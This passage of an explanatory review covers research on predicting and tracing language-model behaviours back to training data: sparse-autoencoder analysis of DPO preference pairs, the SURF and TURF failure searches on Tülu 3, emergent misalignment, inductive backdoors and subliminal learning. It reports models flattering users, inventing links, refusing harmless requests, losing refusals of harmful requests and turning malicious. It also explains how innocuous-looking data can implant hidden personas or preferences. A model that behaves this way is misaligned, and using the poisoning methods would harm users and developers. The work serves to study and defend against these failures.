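Here x is the list of activations, f is the longer list, W and b are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The autoencoder then reconstructs x from f. Because it has to do this accurately from only a few non-zero entries, each entry of f, called a feature, tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as apologies or web links.

Bhalla and colleagues trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features, of which about 128 were active on an average token. It accounted for 83% of the variation in the model's activations on Dolci, though the autoencoder was not trained on that dataset. GPT-5-mini wrote descriptions of what the features had in common. Many features were too narrow to be useful alone, so the researchers grouped those that tended to be active together. One group covered discussions of Judaism and Christianity. The paper's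 main text and appendix differ on which layer of the model the autoencoder was applied to and which texts it was trained on, so the work would be difficult to repeat exactly.

### Starting from response features

One of the two analyses starts from a group of response features and finds the parts of the dataset where the labels favour it. Suppose the internet provider applies this to its support data, and one group contains five features related to reassurance. The analysis has three steps:

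1. Add up how active each group of features is across both answers in a pair, ignoring which answer won, and cluster the pairs with similar totals. Pairs about outages end up together whether the reassuring answer was the preferred or the rejected one.
2. Count the reassurance features that are active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer, subtract the count for the rejected answer, and divide by five. If the counts are four and two, the pair scores (4 − 2)/5 = 0.4.
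3. Subtract the average score of all other pairs from the average score of the outage pairs:

Δ = (average score inside the cluster) − (average score outside it)

If the outage pairs average 0.40 and the rest average 0.10, Δ is 0.30. The labels favour reassurance more strongly for outages than for other topics, so the provider should expect training to make the assistant more reassuring about outages.

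The first step has to cluster the pairs without using which answer won, because otherwise the comparison would only recover the researchers' own clustering. The third step includes a subtraction because preferred answers may be longer, which gives every feature more chance to appear. But if the labels favoured reassurance equally for every topic, the subtraction would make Δ 0 everywhere, and a ranking by Δ would miss a preference that affected the whole dataset.

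For Dolci, the researchers compared 814 groups of features across 512 clusters of pairs, with a median of 401 pairs per cluster. They kept only results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

Unlike a list of criticisms based on prompts, these scores depend on the labels, and swapping every label would reverse every sign.

### Starting from prompts

The other analysis starts from what users ask. It groups features that tend to appear in the same prompts, and separately groups response features that tend to rise or fall together between the rejected and preferred answers. For each group of prompt features, it selects the pairs whose prompts express that group most strongly. It then computes the same difference of averages, between the response features' shifts in those pairs and their shifts in the rest.

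The prompt-first analysis can show whether the labels favour refusing dangerous requests, which is a useful safeguard, or refusing harmless requests for advice, which is excessive caution. An overall count might show only that preferred answers contain more refusals.

Neither analysis gives extra weight to unusual examples, and both exclude some of the rarest material. The feature-first analysis drops the 5% of pairs with the least feature activity, and the prompt-first analysis drops any feature that appears in fewer than 200 examples. A single unusual question could not produce its own finding in either analysis.

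### Did the predicted changes happen?

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's supervised data and then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO. They gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after DPO and used the autoencoder to measure how its answers changed. The R-squared between predicted and observed changes was 0.9 for the feature-first analysis and 0.58 for the prompt-first analysis.

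Goodfire, the company behind the study, presented the first figure as evidence that developers can predict, before training, which behaviours DPO will amplify or suppress. The predictions did use only the data and the pre-DPO model, but three things make 0.9 less impressive than it looks.

The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs. DPO is designed to make a model's answers more like the preferred ones, so close agreement on these prompts partly confirms that training worked. That agreement does not show how the model behaves off-distribution.

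The same autoencoder measured both the predictions and the outcomes. If it has no feature for some kind of dishonesty, that dishonesty is missing from both and cannot lower the score.

The paper describes the results as correlations. If the figures are squared correlations, they measure how closely the points follow a straight line, so predictions that were all double the true values would score just as well. The paper also gives no simple baseline, such as predictions based on word counts or formatting.

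The lower figure is more relevant to rare groups because it comes from the prompt-first test, which concerned changes on particular kinds of prompt. These often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, whereas the feature-first test concerned changes in response features across the whole dataset. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such small groups may not change the model's behaviour noticeably. Small groups also give noisier averages, which would lower the agreement even if the groups did have an effect. Rarity made the predictions less reliable under either explanation, and comparing accuracy across groups of different sizes would help to separate the two.

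### The predicted loss of safety

The feature-first analysis found parts of Dolci where the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, which suggested that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards. The researchers tested this prediction on separate safety benchmarks, which include prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The results are therefore more direct evidence about off-distribution behaviour than the correlations are.

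They also tried to prevent the loss. For each answer, they measured how strongly the model's activations pointed in a direction associated with refusal. One method filtered out the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored highest on this measure relative to the preferred answer.

Another remedy, reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes the DPO loss to:

−log σ(m + λ(s_chosen − s_rejected))

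Here m is the usual DPO difference in scores, s is an answer's refusal score, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the preferred answer complies (s = −1), the rejected one refuses (s = 1), and λ is −1, the added term is +2. At the start of training, when m is 0, this lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 and cuts the pressure to comply to about a quarter of its usual strength. If the preferred answer is the refusal, the term is −2, and the pressure to refuse rises by about three quarters. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals beyond what the data would teach, whereas filtering can only remove existing pressure.

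The table shows the average rate of harmful answers.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Safety fell, as predicted, in all three models trained on Dolci, though only slightly in Olmo 3 7B. It also fell in Tülu 3 70B, which was trained on a different preference dataset. A developer who had seen one such loss might have predicted the others without an autoencoder, so the benchmark results alone do not show that the analysis predicted better than a simple guess.

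The filtering results are stronger evidence because they link the loss to particular pairs. Removing 5% of the data brought Llama's rate of harmful answers back to its level before DPO and left the other three models safer than before. The feature analysis was useful for raising the suspicion about refusals, but the filter did not use the autoencoder's features. A single refusal direction, which is a simpler tool, was enough to find the pairs responsible.

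Reward shaping reduced harmful answers further, but it also made the models more likely to turn down harmless requests. Before DPO, the four models answered 88% to 90% of the harmless requests in one benchmark. The range was 98% to 100% after ordinary DPO, 93% to 98% with filtering, and 80% to 96% with reward shaping. With reward shaping, three of the models answered fewer harmless requests than before DPO. For the two smaller models, the results of both remedies are the best of several settings, so they may overstate how well the remedies work. For the two larger models, the researchers tried only one setting of each remedy.

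They also tried activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations during training. The original version generally worked less well than reward shaping and made the refusal direction less effective at controlling the model afterwards. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that requests the unwanted behaviour, which is meant to make the model less likely to learn it as a general habit. It did not consistently improve safety.

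### Four behaviours found through small groups

The prompt-first analysis highlighted four narrower patterns in Dolci. In one, the preferred answers to physics questions flattered the user. When a user complained that nobody could explain what a photon is, the preferred answer called their concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected answer just gave a definition. The other three involved crude fan fiction about flatulence, web links in answers on sensitive topics, and details of well-known AI benchmarks.

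For each pattern, the researchers tested Llama on 100 prompts. The physics prompts contained nonsense equations, and GPT-5.5 rated how much each answer praised the user's question. The benchmark prompts described a benchmark without naming it. They counted a link as made up if it did not lead to a working page.

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Flagged examples removed | Strongest reward shaping |
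|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise in physics answers (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | Not reported | 1.80 |
| Fan-fiction content rating | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 to 3.91 | Not reported |
| Made-up links in 100 answers | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Benchmarks correctly named | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

All four behaviours increased after DPO, as predicted. The rise in made-up links stands out because a user seeking help with a sensitive subject could receive several links that don't work.

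These four successes do not establish a success rate, because Bhalla and colleagues chose them from a long ranked list as among the most interesting and egregious cases. They do not report how many other flagged patterns failed to appear after training, so a developer cannot tell how many false alarms to expect. They also based the physics and fan-fiction prompts on groups they had found in the training data, so those tests cover new questions similar to ones in that data.

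On a broader set of 15 sycophancy tests, the model already scored high before DPO and changed only slightly afterwards. The researchers found few clearly sycophantic answers in Dolci outside the physics group, so the narrow prediction fits the data. But the physics test measured praise, and a model can praise a question and still correct the mistake in it, so more praise does not show that the model became more willing to agree with false physics.

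Reading the answers for sycophancy may not be enough, either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training on neutral data can pass on a tendency to agree with users. Its experiments include a model trained on Dolci.

Removing the examples that had revealed a behaviour did little to prevent it. Two fan-fiction filters, which removed 0.3% and 0.1% of the pairs, barely changed the rating. Even removing the 3.75% of pairs with links in the preferred answer left 354 made-up links. Of the four behaviours, only made-up links fell by a statistically significant amount under the best remedy.

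The small groups pointed to real changes but were probably not their main cause. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the behaviours are tied to wider patterns in the data. They found a much larger group of similar fan fiction in the supervised data from the earlier stage of training, and they think DPO may have amplified what the model learned there. Someone who checked only the preference data would have been warned of the changes but would have missed much of their source.

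The remedies worked better when the researchers knew exactly which traits they had added. They altered 5% of the training data to teach Llama traits such as excessive cheerfulness or constant use of the word "goblin". Most of the remedies greatly reduced these traits, although removing individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse ones. Related habits were still hard to separate. In another experiment, discouraging one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as tables and emoji.

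### Describing the labels without training the model

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on preference data in a simpler way. They subtracted one answer's general text embedding from the other's and trained a small autoencoder on the differences, with 32 features and about four active for each pair. They then had a language model describe the features and used a regression to estimate how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

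The method distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its candidate answers differ, from the preferences its labels show. A developer who uses it does not have to choose in advance which characteristics to examine, as they would when counting secular and traditional answers.

The features predicted labels with an average AUROC of 0.672 across the datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Bhalla and colleagues instead predicted how a trained model's answers would change. The forum post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* notes that relatively few studies try to predict behaviour from training data.

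Movva and colleagues tested one consequence for training. In data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. A reward model trained on these data chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions on a separate benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 answer pairs that most strongly showed this pattern raised the score to 46.2%, without a significant loss elsewhere. The refusal feature appeared in 16% of the pairs, so a search for outliers could easily have missed this harmful signal.

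Movva and colleagues' approach would be less useful for detecting lies about an outage. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. If the provider's labels favoured false reassurance, the method might reveal a preference for reassuring answers, but someone would still have to check those answers against the fault log.

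Analysing preference data can also suggest where a learned preference might generalize badly. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Most of the labellers were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggested that they disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could carry the dislike over to questions where sustainability matters, but they did not test this.

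## Tülu 3: small groups of examples with wide effects

Bhalla and colleagues started from preference data and predicted changes, while other researchers start from a failure and trace it back to the training data. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic did the latter in 2025, when it found datasets that had caused Claude to repeat details from fictional stories about misaligned AI. Outsiders can do the same only if the developer has published its data, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3, a family of models it made by further training Llama 3.1.

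Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3 to its roughly 940,000 supervised fine-tuning examples. Developers assemble such data from separate collections, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims. The examples in a chunk demonstrate the behaviour but seldom show when it is inappropriate. If the prompts also share an incidental feature, such as a turn of phrase, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever that feature appears.

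Commercial models have similar habits. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it answered "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Haiku could evidently do the sum, but its answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 20 attempts at each version, it always said no to "Is 2+5=7?" and never said no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

### How SURF searches for failures

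SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) starts from a written description of a failure, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. It also needs a pool of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract these from the prompts in Tülu 3's training data. Each round of the search then has five steps:

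1. SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts. In the first round, every attribute is equally likely.
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all the attributes drawn for it.
3. The model under test answers the prompt.
4. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. A score above 70 means an unmistakable failure.
5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. It weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that used it, and these weights set the odds for the next draw.

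Suppose SURF has kept three prompts. One scored 90 and used the attributes "asks about an invention" and "is short". Another scored 80 and used "asks about an invention" and "names a scientist". The third scored 30 and used "is short" and "is in Russian". Adding up the scores for each attribute gives weights of 170 for inventions, 120 for shortness, 80 for scientists and 30 for Russian. The next draw therefore has a 42.5% chance of picking inventions and a 7.5% chance of picking Russian.

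If no kept prompt used an attribute, its weight is 0, so each search soon narrows to one region. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel to find more varied failures.

### What the percentages measure

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on seven models and reported how many of the 75 final outputs for each kind of failure really were failures.

| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Writes unneeded code |
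|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 47% |

SURF looks for failures and keeps the worst cases it finds, so the table does not mean that GPT-5.1 refuses every harmless request. With the usual settings, the 15 searches try tens of thousands of prompts in total. If the model failed on only 75 of 50,000 prompts, or 0.15%, the figure in the table could still be 100%. Ordinary users would see a failure rate even lower than 0.15%, because the search steers towards prompts that cause failures.

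A low figure isn't fully reassuring either, because the attributes came from Tülu 3's data and the search could miss a trigger specific to another company's data.

The failures were repeatable, though. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Failures became much rarer when the researchers added the system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so someone using Claude with those prompts would see these failures less often than in the tests without them.

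Estimating how often users encounter a failure requires a random sample of what they write. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog how it took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, generated a new final answer to each with five of its recent models, and graded the answers for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. It then compared the rates with estimates from its own current traffic. Random sampling needs a very large sample to find rare failures, which a directed search can find with far fewer prompts.

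### How TURF traces a failure to the data

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) takes a prompt and a bad answer and looks for the feature of the prompt that triggered the answer. The preparation is the same for every failure. A language model writes ten attributes for each training prompt and ten for each training answer, and an embedding model converts them all to vectors. TURF then groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.

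Tracing one failure takes four steps:

1. A judge model describes the bad answer in ten attributes without knowing what was wrong with it. A second judge, which has the description of the failure, picks the three most responsible. With a single judge, the researchers tended to get useless attributes such as "didn't follow instructions".
2. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
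3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes appears among the examples they came from.
4. It matches the attributes of the failing prompt to their nearest clusters and names the one with the highest count as the trigger.

In one case, a user asked the model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or less and without code, but it responded with code. Of the 1,000 training examples matched to code-filled answers, the description "mentions a programming concept" fit 847, and "is in Korean" fit 3.

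These counts don't adjust for how common a feature is in the whole dataset. Suppose half of all training prompts ask for an explanation and 0.1% use elaborate vocabulary. The first feature would get about 500 hits by chance alone, and the second would get one. If the real counts were 520 and 300, TURF would name the request for an explanation, although elaborate vocabulary is far more strongly associated with the behaviour. Someone therefore needs to check any trigger TURF suggests by counting or retraining.

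### The habits and their sources

The groups of examples behind Tülu 3's habits varied enormously in size.

| Pattern in the training data | Examples | Share of the data | Habit in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's identity | 220 | 0.02% | Credits other companies' models to Ai2 |
| False claims about inventors | About 250 | 0.03% | Denies true claims about inventors |
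| "Elucidate", mostly in coding data | About 2,000 uses | About 0.2% | Writes code in reply to formal language |
| LaTeX in one mathematics set | About 15,000 | 1.6% | Imagines the output of a software tool |
| Two-part mathematics problems | Over 100,000 | Over 10% | Ends with "I hope it is correct" |

The identity examples were meant to teach Tülu 3 who made it. Ai2's *Tulu 3 Datasets* contains only 24 distinct exchanges of this kind and repeats them. Some are greetings or empty messages, but every question about who built a model is about Tülu, and the answer is always Ai2. Only one answer names the maker of another company's model, in passing, when it compares Tülu with ChatGPT. The trained model sometimes said that Ai2 had made other models, including Claude. For this trigger, TURF found 212 hits out of 1,000. If the 220 identity examples were the only ones with that feature, chance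 would have produced about 0.2 hits.

The false-premise questions came from CoCoNot, a collection of about 11,000 prompts used to teach models to push back instead of going along with a user's mistake. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers deny the claim. After training on these, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod, though he did. Correcting mistakes is a useful learned value, but the model applied it based on the form of the question instead of whether the claim was false.

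Formal vocabulary is a less obvious trigger. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. When a prompt unrelated to coding used formal words like this, Tülu 3 sometimes replied with unrequested code.

LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, appears in 23% of the prompts in one mathematics dataset, which makes up 6.8% of the training data, but in only 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers use SymPy, a program for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run programs, so it sometimes made up SymPy's output. Murray and colleagues took problems from another collection and added LaTeX without changing the mathematics. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the made-up output was often wrong. Tülu 3 kept this habit after reinforcement learning on mathematics, although that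 stage rewards correct answers.

A similar test used a format from Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. The format was applied to 1,500 logic questions, with no request for brevity. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2, a model from another developer, changed little in length or accuracy, so the format had not simply made the questions harder.

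Neither later training nor greater model size reliably removed these habits. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which. The habits they measured at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters appeared at all three sizes. Putting earlier exchanges before a question about an invention did make false denials less common, even when those exchanges were also denials. Murray and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the habit for short, standalone questions, and that any added context made the prompt less like its training examples.

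### Retraining with examples removed or added

To test whether the link between the data and the model's habit in the invention case was a coincidence, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of examples in which the answer denied a false claim or accepted a true one. Either removing denials or adding acceptances made models reject true claims less often. Adding acceptances is attractive because it keeps the examples used to train the intended behaviour.

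They also trained models with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Leaving it out lowered the general rate of false denials, so the 250 invention questions were not the only cause. The rest of CoCoNot, which is much larger, had made the model more willing to contradict people, and the 250 questions tied that willingness to one kind of question. In all these runs, models still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time, so the remedy preserved this useful behaviour.

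A similar experiment removed the phrase "I hope it is correct" from the mathematics answers. In the original data, the phrase appeared in 93% of answers to problems in the two-part format. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as its source. None of these experiments repeated the full sequence of later training, so the exact effect on a finished model is uncertain.

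### Tracing a loss of refusals with activations

TURF describes data in words and, in this study, covered only supervised fine-tuning. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) instead used model activations to trace a failure in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model, to preference data. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In one example, adding a word limit raised the compliance rate from 0% to 95%.

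They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that showed this pattern most cleanly. For each request, they ran the answers from before and after DPO through the earlier model and averaged its activations over each answer. They then subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average to get a list of numbers that represents the change in behaviour. The probe is the average of the 150 lists.

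They then did the same for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. Cosine similarity measures how closely this difference matches the probe. A pair should score well above 0 if the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, well below 0 if the reverse is true, and near 0 if the answers differ only in length. Scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

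To test the ranking, they changed the data, repeated DPO and measured harmful answers to 120 real user prompts of this type.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four source models | 84% |

Removing pairs by the probe's ranking worked better than removing them by a language model's toxicity scores or a gradient-based method, though both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the finished probe, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. *Concept Influence* (2026) supports the general approach. It reports that simple probes performed about as well as influence functions and ran more than ten times faster. Influence functions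 estimate how much each training example affected a model.

The largest reduction, 84%, is less impressive than it looks. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and each way of ranking the data identified a different set of four as the source of the problem. The 84% figure comes from the set that worked best. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing every pair that involved any of the four would discard about 37% of the data.

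Swapping labels worked better than removing pairs, so Xiao and Aranguri suggested that many labels were systematically wrong. GPT-4o had graded the candidate answers, and the highest-graded one became the preferred answer. But several of the top-ranked pairs were about crude comedy, where people might reasonably disagree about whether to refuse. Swapping slightly reduced the model's mathematics score, and both removing and swapping made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

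This failure came from the 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, whereas the identity and invention cases came from tiny groups. The data also included contrasting examples, since a refusal was preferred to compliance in the lowest-ranked pairs, but the model still learned to comply.

### What an analyst could have seen beforehand

Most of the patterns behind Tülu 3's habits could have been found before training, for example by counting uses of LaTeX or the word "elucidate" in each dataset. But a search for isolated examples would probably have missed the invention questions, because they were nearly identical to each other in form. Counting the examples in each group would have shown that these questions were rare, but the obvious response of adding more of them would have made the false denials worse.

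The data lacked contrasting cases, meaning prompts of the same form that call for a different answer. A question about something Franklin did invent distinguishes the rule "deny false claims" from the rule "deny claims in this form", much as moving the coin in CoinRun distinguishes between two goals. "Who made Claude?" does the same for the identity examples.

The internet provider's support data could have such a gap. Suppose 40 customers ask why the company charged them twice, and each gets the honest answer that the records show only one charge. If no training conversation involves a real double charge, the assistant may learn to deny double charges whatever the records show. It would then give false answers to customers who really were charged twice.

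An analyst could look for this by grouping prompts of similar form and checking whether the answers within each group ever differ in kind. But uniform answers are often correct. "Who built you?" should always get the same reply, and so should many dangerous requests. For each uniform group, the analyst therefore has to ask whether a user could send a prompt of the same form that deserves a different answer.

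It is unknown how well that check would predict failures, because Murray and colleagues worked backwards from habits they had already found and did not count how many similar patterns had no detectable effect on the model. Testing this would require listing the uniform groups before training, predicting a failure for each, and comparing the success rate with that for groups of the same size whose answers vary. Xiao and Aranguri's probe can't predict failures before training either, because building it requires answers from the model after DPO.

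## Fine-tuning sets in which no example stands out

The examples behind Tülu 3's habits were part of a much larger mixture, so an analyst could have compared them with the rest. But some fine-tuning sets contain only one kind of example, so a method that scores each example by its distance from the others finds no outliers. Training on such a set can still change a model's behaviour far outside the topic of the data.

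### One flaw in every example

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in early 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The fine-tuned model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

How often models trained on insecure code give misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, 7.5% of the answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% from a model trained on secure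 code. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment score by 32 points when the question asked for the model's wish, but by less than 3 points when a user complained of being bored.

Flawed training data can cause broad misalignment even when it contains no code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers had this effect, while correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, one model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

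Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurdly wrong ones, so the datasets that are harder for a reviewer to catch were at least as harmful. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because models trained on absurd answers gave more satirical replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent.

A reviewer with the right expertise could still recognise each answer as wrong, but would find it much harder to tell from any one answer that the model will turn malicious elsewhere, partly because the effect depends on how many wrong answers the set contains. In mixed sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but code required 75%. A sparse autoencoder feature that responds to toxic characters in fiction and online text became more active with only 5% bad data, when the behavioural tests still showed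 no misalignment. This could serve as an early warning, but only after some training, because the feature has to be measured in the fine-tuned model.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues think pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a careful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character and its other behaviors. In support of this, artificially strengthening the feature for such a character made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

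### Harmless answers that imply a character

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) found similar effects with answers that contain no mistake or harm. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the model names a bird species, always by a name that was used in the 19th century but no longer is. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It described the telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

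Other small sets had comparable effects:

- **Old city names:** Training on the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model act as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s.
- **Israeli dishes:** A model trained to name only Israeli food gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.
- **Biographical details:** After training on 90 harmless personal details that together fit Adolf Hitler, a model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. No single detail identified him.

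Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, treating the fine-tuned model as a guess about who is speaking:

P(speaker | data) ∝ P(data | speaker) × P(speaker)

Suppose a modern speaker asked to name a bird gives an archaic name 10% of the time, and a 19th-century speaker does so 50% of the time. One archaic name favours the 19th-century speaker by a factor of five, which is weak evidence. Ten such names favour that speaker by a factor of 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. Someone who inspects the examples one at a time never sees evidence stronger than a factor of five.

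A third possible speaker, a modern one who uses old names only for birds, has the same P(data | speaker) as the 19th-century one. The choice between them therefore depends on P(speaker), which comes from the model and how it is trained. The researchers suggest that pretraining text includes many people from the 19th century and nobody who is old-fashioned only about birds, which makes the 19th-century persona easier to learn. CoinRun's training levels had the same ambiguity, since they never separated "get the coin" from "run to the end".

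This explanation came after the results. Betley, Cocola and colleagues offer no general theory for predicting how a given dataset will generalize, and expect one to be hard to find.

Examples that have little effect alone can have a large effect when mixed with clean, contrasting ones, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. When they added current bird names to the archaic ones in a small Qwen3 model's training data, the share of answers with a 19th-century persona rose from 8.1% to 71.9% on one kind of prompt. Contrasting examples reduced Tülu 3's false denials by helping it learn when a behaviour is appropriate, but they can also help a model learn when to misbehave. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore badly underestimate its effect.

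*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for datasets with such side effects and produced 6,575, each with about 150 examples. Only dozens were known before. Machine learning researchers who read some of the datasets predicted the side effects correctly only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from practice, in which Anthropic reported that data intended to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

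### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, even an expert reader has nothing to recognise. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as "192, 437, 362", and discard any answer that contains anything else.
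3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on these lists without the instruction.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, but how often depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students in two ways on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its parameters freely, and 87% of the time when they used a rank-1 adapter, which restricts the change in each of the model's weight matrices to a single direction. Both figures come from the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so they show how large the effect can become rather than what a typical training run would produce.

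Direct questions can miss the preference. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but they still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers such as stories.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the signal lies in the individual lists. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 lists from a biased teacher. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw that followed those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order and no connection to the prompts. Small Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

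At least in Pythia, then, the overall frequencies of the numbers carried much of the preference. A number that appears slightly too often looks normal in any one list. An analyst could detect the excess by comparing the counts with those from an unbiased teacher, but could not tell from the counts that the excess had anything to do with cats.

The same lists can have little effect on a different model. When teacher and student were copies of one Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar limit for skills. A teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved letter counting in a student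 built on the same model, but a student built on a different one scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect also varied with the animal and the model in models that process both pictures and text. The largest increase it reports was from 30.5% to 40.4%.

Knowing which model produced the training signal may be more informative than reading the data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the teacher from that of the text by having a misaligned teacher supply probabilities for text that another model had written. When the teacher misbehaved in medical tutoring, the student gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whether the text came from a model that misbehaved in medical tutoring or one that misbehaved in sports summaries.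 When the teacher misbehaved in sports summaries, the rates were 13% and 16% on the same two sets of text.

The data still affected how much misalignment passed to the student. In a Llama model, misalignment averaged 71.5% after training on varied everyday prompts and 31.8% after training on mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% before training. Misalignment also spread when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it, so reviewing the text might not reveal the source of the problem.

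### The same data with other models and shorter training

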